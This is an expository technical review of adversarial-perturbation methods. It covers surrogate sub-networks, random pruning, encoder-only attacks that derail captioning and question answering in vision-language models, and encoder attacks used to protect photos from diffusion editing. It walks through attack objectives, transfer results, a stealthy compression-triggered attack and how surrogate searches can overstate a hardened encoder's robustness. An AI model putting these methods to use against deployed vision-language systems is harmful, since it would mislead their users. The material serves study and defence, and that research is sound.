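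Averaging ten siblings cuts the squared error to 0.3 and raises the cosine with g to 1/√1.3, or about 0.88. One pass through the parent gives g exactly, so in this linear picture averaging only approximates the parent's gradient, using ten times the computation. If averaging produces perturbations that transfer better than the parent's own, the reason must be that the average loss over many sub-networks has a different shape from the parent's loss.

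### Ghost networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, made many variants of one trained image classifier without training any of them. In Inception networks, they applied dropout throughout, setting each activation to zero with a small probability Λ and dividing the rest by 1 − Λ to keep the average unchanged. In residual networks, each block adds its output to a copy of its input, which arrives through a skip connection. Li and colleagues multiplied that copy by a random number between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ. The residual variants keep every part of the parent, so they are not sub-networks in the strict sense.

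Λ was chosen so that accuracy fell by about 10%, which gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 and only 0.006 for Inception-v3. The table shows the percentage of ten-step attacks from each parent that fooled the other classifiers in the test.

| Network used in the search | Networks per step | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact parent | 1 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| One ghost network throughout | 1 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
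| A new ghost network at each step | 1 | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| The same ten ghost networks at each step | 10 | 28.8 | 6.3 |
| Ten new ghost networks at each step | 10 | 35.9 | 12.3 |

A single ghost network was a much worse surrogate than the intact parent, but using a different ghost network at every step worked better than the parent. This took no extra computation, because each step still used one network. Variety among the networks also seems to matter more than training them separately. With the same amount of computation, thirty ghost networks made from one ResNet-50 fooled the test models 38.3% of the time, compared with 33.6% for three separately trained ResNet-50s.

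Other groups later got different results for how much ghost networks help. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), ghost networks raised the success rate of targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. But in *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) measured an average success rate of 29.7% for ghost networks over 16 target models, compared with 42.0% for a standard attack on the intact ResNet-50.

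### Random parameter pruning

RaPA (random parameter pruning attack) makes five copies of the surrogate at each step and sets a random 1% to 5% of the weights in the linear and normalisation layers to zero, with a different selection in each copy. It updates the perturbation using the average of the five gradients, then selects new weights for the next step. Su and colleagues ran it for up to 1,000 steps with a max-norm limit of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its targeted attacks on the 16 models succeeded in about 72% of cases.

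Most of this gain comes from the normalisation layers. Pruning only those gave 72.1%, while pruning only ResNet-50's single linear layer gave 41.1%. A normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a scale parameter, so setting that parameter to zero replaces the channel's signal with a constant. Random parameter pruning in this network therefore works much like dropout applied to whole channels.

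*Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022) had already used an ensemble of varied pruned copies, but it pruned more selectively, protecting necessary connections. The paper reports gains of up to 10.1 percentage points over earlier methods. When Su and colleagues ran this method on the same 16 models, it averaged 48.0%.

### Overfitting to a few parameters

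Su and colleagues explain their result by overfitting: a perturbation computed on one network comes to rely on a small number of that network's parameters, and it fails on models that lack them. To test this, they scored each parameter by

importance = (∂²L/∂θ²) · θ²

which estimates how much removing the parameter changes the loss on the adversarial image. To avoid second derivatives, they approximated it by the squared product of the parameter and its gradient. Then they removed 0.5% of ResNet-50's parameters and checked whether the attack still worked on what was left. Removing the least important ones changed almost nothing. Removing the most important ones cut success from 98.2% to 16.0% for a simple earlier attack, and from 98.2% to 64.5% for RaPA.

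The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the most important parameters may break the classifier. A broken classifier would rarely output the one label that a targeted attack needs, whatever the perturbation relied on. Su and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that masking these parameters quickly degrades the network. A new attack on each pruned network would have shown how much of the drop comes from this damage. The difference between 16.0% and 64.5% is better evidence, since both attacks were tested with the same kind of pruning.

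Masking the most important parameters during the search did not improve transfer, which suggests that reliance on a few parameters is not the whole problem. Masking the top 1% at each step reduced average success from 42.0% to 0.2%, and masking only the top 0.001% reduced it to 38.9%. Random pruning may do better because it removes important parameters only occasionally and leaves the network working.

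The mathematical argument for the explanation also has gaps. With L as the loss on the attacker's chosen label, which the search lowers, and p as the probability of removing a parameter, Su and colleagues approximate the average loss over random masks by

L + (p(1 − p)/2) · Σ (∂²L/∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

They describe the added sum as a penalty that evens out the importance of the parameters. Their derivation drops another term, −p · Σ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ, because p is small. But for small p the term they keep is also proportional to p, so this is no reason to drop only one of them. (Dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p, as ghost networks do with activations, would have removed the dropped term.)

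The penalty also depends on total importance, not on how unevenly the parameters share it. Importances of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same penalty as 1, 1, 1 and 1. Su and colleagues report a more even distribution for RaPA using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. However, they exponentiate the importances first, so values of 0.01 and 0 become about 1.01 and 1, which are almost equal even though one parameter has all the importance. A low Gini coefficient may therefore just reflect low total importance.

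The formula does support a preference for perturbations that still work after small random changes to the weights. Such perturbations should also be more likely to work on a model with different weights, for much the same reason that perturbations at broad peaks of the loss transfer better than those at narrow ones. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another account, in which ghost networks reduce interactions within the perturbation, meaning the degree to which changes to different pixels work only in combination. The two accounts are compatible. Both treat poor transfer as overfitting to the surrogate, and neither requires the perturbation to depend on a few identifiable parameters.

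### Choosing gradient routes

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, leave the forward pass complete and alter only the backward pass. A residual block turns z into z + F(z), so its derivative is 1 + F′(z). They replace this with

1 + γ · F′(z)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the gradient travels only through the skip connection. They give convolutions and activation functions similar adjustable routes.

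The values of γ came from 2,000 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. Each trial made one-step perturbations for 256 images and counted how many fooled a second network, VGG19. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the resulting attack fooled five other convolutional networks in 84% of cases on average, compared with 28% for the ordinary gradient and 77% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

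In a separate comparison, attacks using randomly chosen routes succeeded in 29.4% of cases on average, compared with 83.9% for selected routes. When Xu and colleagues scored the routes on the surrogate instead of on VGG19, the selected routes still averaged 80.4%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on having a second model, which is some evidence that the ordinary gradient contains components of little use even on the surrogate. The selection takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images, but it can be reused for any number of later attacks on the same surrogate.

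### Success on the parent itself

Nearly all these gains are in transfer to a different model. Su and colleagues also report success on the intact parent network, which is the relevant figure when the parent is the full model. The table compares targeted success rates, in per cent, for RaPA and for an attack on the intact network that only resizes the image at random. Both attacks used five passes per step.

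| Parent | Intact search, on parent | RaPA, on parent | Intact search, on six transformer models | RaPA, on six transformer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 9.2 | 45.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 5.3 | 40.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 1.3 | 27.8 |

Random pruning greatly improved transfer to the transformer models and slightly reduced success on the parent. These attacks had up to 1,000 steps and a generous size limit, so almost any reasonable search would have come close to 100% success. The loss could be larger with the eight or ten steps typical of adversarial training. Li and colleagues had mixed results on parent networks. When they added ghost networks to a competition-winning attack on eight networks, success rose by about three points on two of the eight and fell by about two points on another.

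The methods also save no computation. A network with scattered zeros among its weights normally takes as long to run as the intact one, and RaPA runs five such networks at every step. Even if the software skipped every silenced channel in ResNet-50, a typical convolution would still need about 90% of its multiplications (0.95 × 0.95).

*Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) comes closer to using a surrogate to reduce computation, because it samples sub-networks to speed up single-step adversarial training. A sampled sub-network can save time there only if whole blocks or channels are left out of the computation, and the ghost-network results suggest that a single fixed sample would be a poor choice.

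## The vision encoder as surrogate for a vision-language model

Random pruning saves no computation, but a search on a vision-language model, which describes pictures or answers questions about them, can leave out most of the network. As in some image generators, the picture enters through an encoder, and the search can run on that encoder alone, which often has less than a fifth of the model's parameters. Because the encoder is an upstream component, the risk is that a perturbation meets the substitute objective set on the encoder without having the intended effect on the full model's output.

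### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three stages. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector of numbers, called its features. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the widely used encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 produces 256 vectors with 1,024 entries each. A projection then converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors, which have 4,096 entries in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The language model takes the converted vectors and the text of the question as input and generates an answer.

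The language model receives the image only as the vision encoder's features. If a perturbation gave a photograph of a dog exactly the features of a photograph of a lamp, the language model would receive the same input as for the lamp and would describe a lamp. If the search only moves the features away from their original values, the result is less predictable, because the search doesn't determine what the new features resemble.

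### The fall in captioning and question answering

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on the encoder alone. Their search lowers the cosine similarity between the patch features of the original and perturbed images, without using the question or the correct answer. They ran 100 steps with max-norm limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and tested 500 attacked images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B. The table gives average scores for the three models.

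| Task and dataset | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, COCO | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captioning, Flickr30k | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Whether an object is present, POPE | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

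The captioning score, CIDEr, measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100. A score of 5.8 means the captions share almost nothing with the human ones. The paper's abstract reports drops of 94.5% for captioning and 75.7% for visual question answering. Both figures are for the 4/255 limit, and each comes from a single dataset. On VQAv2, the other question-answering dataset, the models kept more than half their accuracy.

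The POPE score doesn't establish that the attack can make models hallucinate objects, though Mei and colleagues read it as a sign of this. POPE uses the F1 score, which combines the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. On a balanced set, a model that answered "yes" to everything would hallucinate as much as possible and still score 67. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 42.8, so it must have answered "no" for at least 45% of the objects that were present.

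### Searching the encoder or the whole model

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mei and colleagues also tried a joint attack that changes the language model's hidden states as well as the encoder's features. On Flickr30k at 4/255, the joint attack lowered the captioning score to 5.4, compared with 6.3 when only the encoder was attacked, but took 3 hours 9 minutes instead of 50 minutes. On COCO, it took 3 hours 11 minutes instead of 52 minutes and was slightly less effective, lowering the score to 7.3 instead of 7.1. They conclude that including the language model adds little to the attack.

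That conclusion applies to this joint objective, which still doesn't use the correct answer. An end-to-end search directly lowers the probability of the correct caption or answer. The next table compares the encoder search with two end-to-end attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, APGD and an ensemble, apparently all at 4/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the ensemble combines several end-to-end attacks. The times are for the complete COCO evaluation, but Mei and colleagues estimated the end-to-end times from a subset.

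| Search | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | Hours, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 1.3 |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| End to end, APGD | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| End to end, ensemble | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

The encoder search did better than APGD on both captioning datasets, even though APGD used the correct captions and the whole model. APGD optimises the probability of particular reference captions, which is only a stand-in for the CIDEr score. In the examples Mei and colleagues show, captions under APGD keep part of the original scene, such as "in the water", while captions under the encoder attack describe something unrelated.

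The ensemble lowered the model's score more than the encoder search did on all three datasets. The difference was largest on TextVQA, where the ensemble left no correct answers and the encoder search left more than a quarter of the original score. An encoder search can therefore underestimate how badly the full model can fail.

Mei and colleagues report that an encoder search with 50 steps and a limit of 8/255 was about eight times as fast as the ensemble. With 100 steps and a limit of 4/255, the encoder search on COCO was about five times as fast as the ensemble and three times as fast as APGD.

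The same encoder perturbation also works for every task. When Mei and colleagues used APGD to attack answers on VQAv2 and then asked for captions of the same images, the COCO score was still 58.5, compared with 7.1 for images from the encoder search. APGD perturbations made against captions left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9%, compared with 38.4% for the encoder search. APGD aimed directly at VQAv2 lowered accuracy further, to 25.3%. Searching on the encoder is therefore most useful when the perturbed images have to work for many different questions, and least useful when only one answer matters.

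### Patch features, the class token and the choice of distance

CLIP's encoder also produces a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. CLIP uses it to match images with text, so earlier attacks often tried to change it. But LLaVA passes the patch features to its language model without the class token, so an attack on the class token affects the answer only if the same pixel changes also disturb the patch features.

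On COCO at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.5 when the attack targeted the class token, 7.1 when it targeted the patch features, and 10.5 when it targeted both. Targeting both was weaker than targeting the patch features alone, presumably because part of the limited perturbation went into changing a vector that the language model never receives.

Proposition 2 in the paper gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the class token draws equally on n patches. A change to the class token, traced back through the encoder, then reaches each patch at about 1/n of its original size. The changes to all n patches have a combined length of about √n × 1/n, or 1/√n, of the original change. After allowing for the other paths through one attention layer, Mei and colleagues arrive at

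change in patch features / change in class token ≤ (3 + a small term) / √n

With 256 patches this is about 3/16, or 0.19. The small term is larger in practice than the proof assumes, because it depends on the size of one of the encoder's weight matrices, which the proof takes to be close to 1 and Mei and colleagues measured as 1.23. Putting the measured value into their formula gives about 0.25. The experiment is better evidence than the proposition, because the proof also treats attention as nearly uniform and compares equal changes in the features, whereas the attacks have equal limits on the pixels.

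The measure of distance matters more than the choice of token. The attack on the patch features left a COCO score of 7.1 with cosine similarity and 39.6 with Euclidean distance. Mei and colleagues suggest that a search using Euclidean distance may enlarge a few feature entries to which the projection responds weakly, while cosine similarity changes the direction of the whole vector. On VQAv2 at 4/255, however, Kullback-Leibler divergence lowered accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for cosine similarity, although they describe cosine similarity as the best choice throughout.

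Choosing a target for the features also helps. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pushed the features towards the average features of a group of very different images, and gave more weight to the patches that the encoder's attention marks as important. At 4/255, this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO score from 7.1 to 4.1 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 38.4% to 32.5%.

All these searches used the same encoder and differed only in the substitute objective. Neither paper measured how closely that objective's gradient matches the gradient of the final loss.

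### Features can change without changing the answer

Proposition 1 in *VEAttack* is meant to show that an attack on the encoder reliably influences the language model. Let Δv be the change in the encoder's patch features and Δm the change after the projection. If the projection is linear, then

‖Δm‖ ≥ σ‖Δv‖

where σ is the smallest factor by which the projection can scale the length of a vector. Mei and colleagues measured σ as about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A feature change of length 10 would therefore still have a length of at least 5.97 when it reached the language model.

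The inequality is correct for a linear projection, but it doesn't show whether the answer will change. Suppose the projected features had only two entries and the answer to a question depended only on the first. A change of (0, 6) would not affect the answer, but the smaller change (1, 0) might reverse it. The bound also holds for all changes in the features, including those caused by harmless noise or a slightly brighter image, so it can't be used to distinguish an attack from ordinary variation.

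Even the step through the projection isn't guaranteed for every model. The proof doesn't cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projection has a nonlinear function between two linear layers. OpenFlamingo condenses the patch features into a small, fixed number of vectors, so some changes can disappear before they reach the language model.

Experiments provide direct evidence that language models use only part of what the encoder produces. In *PA-Attack*, Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA kept much of its performance with half the visual tokens masked. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20% of patches that CLIP ViT-L/14 emphasises with the top 20% that LLaVA emphasises while generating a caption. The number of patches in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.04/0.36, or 0.11, so the agreement is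 no better than chance. Attention maps are a rough guide to what a model uses, but this result does not support the idea that the encoder's most prominent patches are the ones that matter for the answer.

An attacker can exploit the difference. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes perturbations made with encoder gradients alone. In its main test, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 96.3% of its full-token accuracy under these perturbations, and the failures appeared when the system discarded some visual tokens to save computation. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) pursues the same aim, also with access to the encoder only. The first paper's result shows that a successful search on the encoder need not be a successful attack on the full model. It doesn't show that large, undirected changes are usually harmless, because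 the attack explicitly preserves the features of important patches.

The small fall on VQAv2 may have a similar cause. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA's output tokens gave slightly less attention to image tokens in question answering than in captioning (0.08 against 0.10 on average) and more to the instruction (0.47 against 0.35). Many questions also have a likely answer that a model can guess without the picture, and an attack that only removes information can't make that answer wrong. In one of the paper's examples of a failed attack, the model still named the brand of a computer monitor correctly because the perturbation hadn't altered the features that identify the brand.

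The language model's reliance on text can't fully explain the accuracy that remained under VEAttack. VT-Attack, an earlier encoder-based method that also uses a text encoder, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 accuracy to 21.4% in 1,000 steps, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack and 25.3% for end-to-end APGD. At least some of the remaining accuracy under VEAttack therefore comes from its objective or its smaller number of steps.

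### Four newer models and larger perturbations

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried encoder-only attacks on four other models, running 50 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their untargeted attack increases the squared distance between the perturbed image's features and those of the original. Their targeted attack reduces the squared distance to the features of another, randomly chosen image. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four runs.

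| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |

Untargeted attacks on FastVLM's vision encoder almost always succeeded, even though it has only 125 million of the model's 7.8 billion parameters. The encoder's share of the parameters shrinks as the language model grows, so the potential saving is largest for the largest models. Zini and colleagues note that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model has the same vision encoder as the 3B version, and that the encoder makes up only 0.9% of the larger model's parameters.

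The limits are much larger than in *VEAttack*. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. Even the 0.05 limit is more than three times the larger of Mei and colleagues' main limits. The larger limits may explain why squared distance worked well here while Euclidean distance did poorly in *VEAttack*. The models and the definition of success also differ.

A language model, Granite-4.0-micro, was used to judge whether each attack had succeeded. For untargeted attacks, it compared one-sentence descriptions of the original and perturbed images and classified whether they described "a different main idea, object, or action". Two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ in this way, for example if one mentions a dog and the other the garden around it. Adding random noise of the same size to each image and counting the supposed successes would measure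 how often such differences are mistaken for successful attacks. Zini and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison of two descriptions of the same unperturbed image.

Other evidence suggests that most of the untargeted successes are real. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* reports that vision-language models are generally robust to small random perturbations when they use all their visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who also used a model as judge, found that the weakest attack on InternVL3's captions succeeded in only 13.4% of cases at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A perturbation alone evidently doesn't make most captions look wrong. But the judge, models and limits differed from those of Zini and colleagues, so the true success rates of their attacks remain uncertain.

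They also found that on Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder search took about 100 seconds to produce an adversarial example, while a search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. On Qwen and Granite, the encoder search used 13–16% of the graphics card's 80 GB of memory, compared with 44–47% for the full model. Leaving out the language model plausibly explains the lower memory use. The timing comparison is a single example, and the full-model search may have failed only because its settings were poor. The ensemble's results show that end-to-end attacks do work on LLaVA.

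### Steering the model towards a chosen description

Targeted attacks did much worse than untargeted ones, although in theory they have the better guarantee. Writing the full model as h(e(x)), as before, with e as the encoder, the argument is

if e(x + δ) = e(t), then h(e(x + δ)) = h(e(t))

where t is the target image. A targeted search that brings its loss to zero must produce the target's description, whatever the language model does with the features. An untargeted search has no such guarantee, however far the features move.

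An untargeted attack succeeds with any features that lead to a wrong description, while a targeted attack has to bring the features close to those of one particular image. Zini and colleagues paired images at random, so the search might have to make the features of a dog in a meadow resemble those of a bedside lamp. Apart from errors by the judge, every failure means that the features still differed from the target's in a way that affected the description. Zini and colleagues don't report how close the features came, so it isn't clear whether a longer search would have helped.

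A larger limit would probably not have helped with Phi-3.5-Vision, whose success rate stayed at about 2% when the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.20. The search may instead have done poorly because it matched features at a different point in the model from the ones that the language model receives, since Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each model's structure. The rate is also so low that the judge's occasional mistakes could account for all of it. Comparing the descriptions of the unperturbed source images with those of the targets would have given the rate expected by chance.

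This method cannot reach some targets. A target image can represent "a lamp in a bedroom", but there may be no image whose features make the language model produce a particular sentence word for word, or give one false answer while getting every other question right. An end-to-end search can directly raise the probability of the chosen words, whereas an encoder search first needs features that would produce them, and finding those features requires the language model.

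### Hardened encoders

Developers can make an encoder more robust by adversarial training and then replace the original with it. TeCoA and FARE are versions of CLIP trained this way on perturbations of up to 4/255. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on each version at 8/255 and tested them on LLaVA-1.5-7B with each version as its encoder. The table gives COCO captioning scores.

| Encoder used in the search | LLaVA with original CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
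|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Perturbations made on the original CLIP had almost no effect on the hardened models. The attacked score of 92.2 is higher than the unattacked score of 88.3, probably because the attacked score covers only 500 images and the unattacked score covers the whole dataset. Someone who hardens a model's encoder but keeps using the original as a surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model had become almost invulnerable.

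In the other direction, perturbations made on either hardened encoder also worked on the original. Mei and colleagues tracked how far the features moved during the search and suggest that a hardened encoder forces the search to make deeper changes that carry over to other encoders. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* similarly found that perturbations transfer better from surrogates trained against small perturbations than from ordinary ones.

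Mei and colleagues don't discuss the most troubling figures, in the last column of the table. A search on FARE's own encoder left the FARE model with a score of 48.6, but perturbations made on TeCoA reduced it to 25.1. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern, with 36.4 and 22.6. As with some quantised classifiers, this is a sign that the direct search fell short. The likely reason is that FARE's training teaches the encoder to keep its features stable under attack, and the search's objective is based on how far those features move, so the stronger this defence is, the less effective the search becomes. An evaluation that relied on this objective would make FARE look nearly twice as robust as it is, by this score.

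### Replaced encoders

Perturbations are also much less reliable when the full model's encoder comes from a different source. At 16/255, perturbations made on the original CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's COCO score only from 138.5 to 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. Those made on FARE lowered the scores further, to 101.4 and 88.0. Perturbations made on Qwen-VL's own encoder reduced Qwen-VL's score to 19.3 but had no visible effect on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. Mei and colleagues found that the features of these encoders form separate clusters. They suggest this is because developers adapt each encoder so thoroughly to its own language model that the encoders retain little in common.

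According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack must meet two conditions to transfer. The perturbation has to change the new encoder's features, and those features then have to change the answer. Their own attack concentrates the perturbation on regions that match a written description of the image. With perturbations made on CLIP, it succeeded on 55.4% of LLaVA's captions, 39.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 41.2% of InternVL3's. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. Part of this gain may come from a looser limit on the perturbation, because their attack applies the 8/255 limit only to the average over all pixels, and the selected regions can change by more.

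A different encoder therefore makes an attack harder but does not reliably prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues searched on three versions of CLIP together and varied the input at random, their attack succeeded on 81.7% of captions from GPT-5.4, whose encoder they could not see. A researcher who only wants to save computation can avoid the problem by using the full model's own encoder, provided she uses the developers' final adapted version and not the public one they started from.

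## The image encoder as surrogate for a latent diffusion model

Many image generators also have an encoder, and researchers have searched for perturbations on it alone to protect photographs. The owner adds a faint perturbation to a photograph before posting it, so that anyone who later edits it with the generator gets a spoiled result. The adversarial search is therefore a defence, and the full model it must work against is the editing tool. The encoder is upstream, as in models that answer in text, but the full model outputs an image.

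### How the model edits a photograph

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise added to an image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, usually with a text prompt guiding each step.

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image. Its encoder E turns an image x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent E(x), and a decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels. One common way to edit a photograph is to encode it, add some noise to the latent, and denoise the result under a prompt that describes the change. Adding more noise lets the model depart further from the original.

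A search through the whole edit needs a backward pass through every denoising step, and the graphics card has to hold the intermediate values from all of them. *MIRAGE* (2026) says these compute and memory requirements are why earlier work on protection concentrated on latent models, where the search can use the encoder.

### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, compared the two searches on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their method is known as PhotoGuard. Its objectives are

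encoder attack: minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²

diffusion attack: minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

where f is the complete edit, x_target is an image such as a plain grey square, and z_target is the latent of such an image. Both attacks ran 200 PGD steps with a max-norm limit of 16/255.

The diffusion attack exceeded the memory of a 40 GB graphics card, so Salman and colleagues computed gradients through only a few denoising steps. They don't report running times. The table compares 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of the unprotected originals. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far apart two sets of images are, so a higher value means better protection. SSIM and PSNR measure the similarity of paired images, so lower values are better.

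| Perturbation | FID | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 | 19.2 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.6 |

The diffusion attack worked better on every measure. With random noise as the baseline, the encoder attack achieved 56% of the diffusion attack's effect by FID, 68% by SSIM and 76% by PSNR. FID is the least reliable of the three here because 60 images is a very small sample for it. Random noise had an FID of 82.6, even though Salman and colleagues describe the resulting edits as almost identical to the originals.

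When the prompt asked for two men in a wedding, the encoder attack still let the model produce men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. The diffusion attack kept the suits from appearing too. The prompt enters the model after the encoder, so a search on the encoder can't account for it.

### Evidence that the weakness is in the encoder

*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) argues that even attacks aimed at the denoiser work mainly by disturbing the encoder. One such attack, AdvDM, raises the denoiser's error in predicting noise. It uses one randomly chosen noise level at a time, so it needs much less memory than an attack on the complete edit.

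Xue and colleagues measured how far three protection methods moved the latent and the pixels, after putting both on a common scale. The change in the latent could be about ten times as large as the change in the pixels. This is expected for PhotoGuard's encoder attack, whose objective is to move the latent. The result for AdvDM is more informative, because its objective is the denoiser's error. However, Xue and colleagues don't give the ratio for random noise, so it isn't clear how much of the enlargement is specific to attacks.

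They also decoded the perturbed latents without denoising them. The decoded images had the same blurs, colours or target patterns as the finished edits, so most of the damage was there before the denoiser ran.

Finally, Xue and colleagues attacked the latent itself, with a perturbation limit nearly ten times the usual one for pixels. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well, and the edited images still resembled what the altered latents depicted. Apparently the denoiser works properly on a latent that already shows the wrong picture. This is the most direct evidence of the three, though they present it with example images rather than a success rate.

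The denoiser's robustness is consistent with the better results of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack. That attack optimises the perturbation over the complete edit. It also acts through the encoder, but it can favour the changes to the latent that most affect the final picture, even if nothing fools the denoiser itself.

### Leaving out the denoiser's gradient

If the encoder is the weak point, the search may not need the denoiser's derivatives. Apart from a weighting factor, the gradient that AdvDM uses is a product of three terms:

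(predicted noise − true noise) × (derivative of the denoiser) × (derivative of the encoder)

Xue and colleagues use score distillation sampling (SDS), which drops the middle term. The denoiser still runs forward to predict the noise, but the backward pass skips it. The next table gives approximate memory and time for each method, and the FID of edits at the weakest and strongest of three settings. FID here compares the edits with a set of ordinary images, so its values aren't comparable with PhotoGuard's. Mist combines AdvDM's objective with an encoder attack.

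| Method | Backward pass through | Memory | Time | FID, weakest edit | FID, strongest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | | | | 62 | 84 |
| AdvDM | denoiser and encoder | 16 GB | 65 s | 252 | 297 |
| AdvDM with SDS | encoder | 8 GB | 30 s | 243 | 299 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | encoder | 8 GB | 30 s | 342 | 375 |
| Mist | denoiser and encoder | 16 GB | 65 s | 347 | 372 |

Dropping the denoiser's derivative halved the memory and more than halved the time, with almost no change in protection. Xue and colleagues also plotted the denoiser's error during the search and found that it followed nearly the same curve with and without the derivative. This comparison measures transfer directly, because the denoiser's error is the objective that both searches are meant to raise.

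By FID, the encoder attack gave more protection than AdvDM, and adding AdvDM's objective to it, as Mist does, brought no clear gain. The table therefore shows that the encoder can replace AdvDM's partial use of the denoiser. It doesn't show whether the encoder can replace a search through the complete edit, because it omits PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, which Xue and colleagues thought required too much computation to run.

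An odder result suggests that the denoiser's error is a poor guide to protection. When Xue and colleagues reversed the search and minimized the error, the edits came out blurred, which also protects the photograph. In a survey of 53 people, this version with SDS scored 4.34 out of 5 for protection, compared with 3.23 for the encoder attack and 2.03 for AdvDM. By FID it gave less protection than either, so FID evidently doesn't capture everything that makes an edit look spoiled to a person.

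### Models that work directly on pixels

Some diffusion models have no encoder and denoise pixels directly. If the encoder is the weak point, these models should be much harder to attack. Xue and Chen (2024) tested this in *Pixel is a Barrier* by running the search separately on each of six models, using the denoiser's error as the loss. The table shows how much the perturbation raised the FID of the edited images.

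| Model | Denoises | FID rise, limit 4/255 | FID rise, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | latents | 36 | 89 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 70 | 181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 68 | 181 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 0 | 1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 1 | 2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 2 | 1 |

Even with four times the limit, perturbations hardly affected the pixel models. Each search ran on the model it targeted, so poor transfer can't be the reason. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack also failed when Xue and Chen tried it on pixel models.

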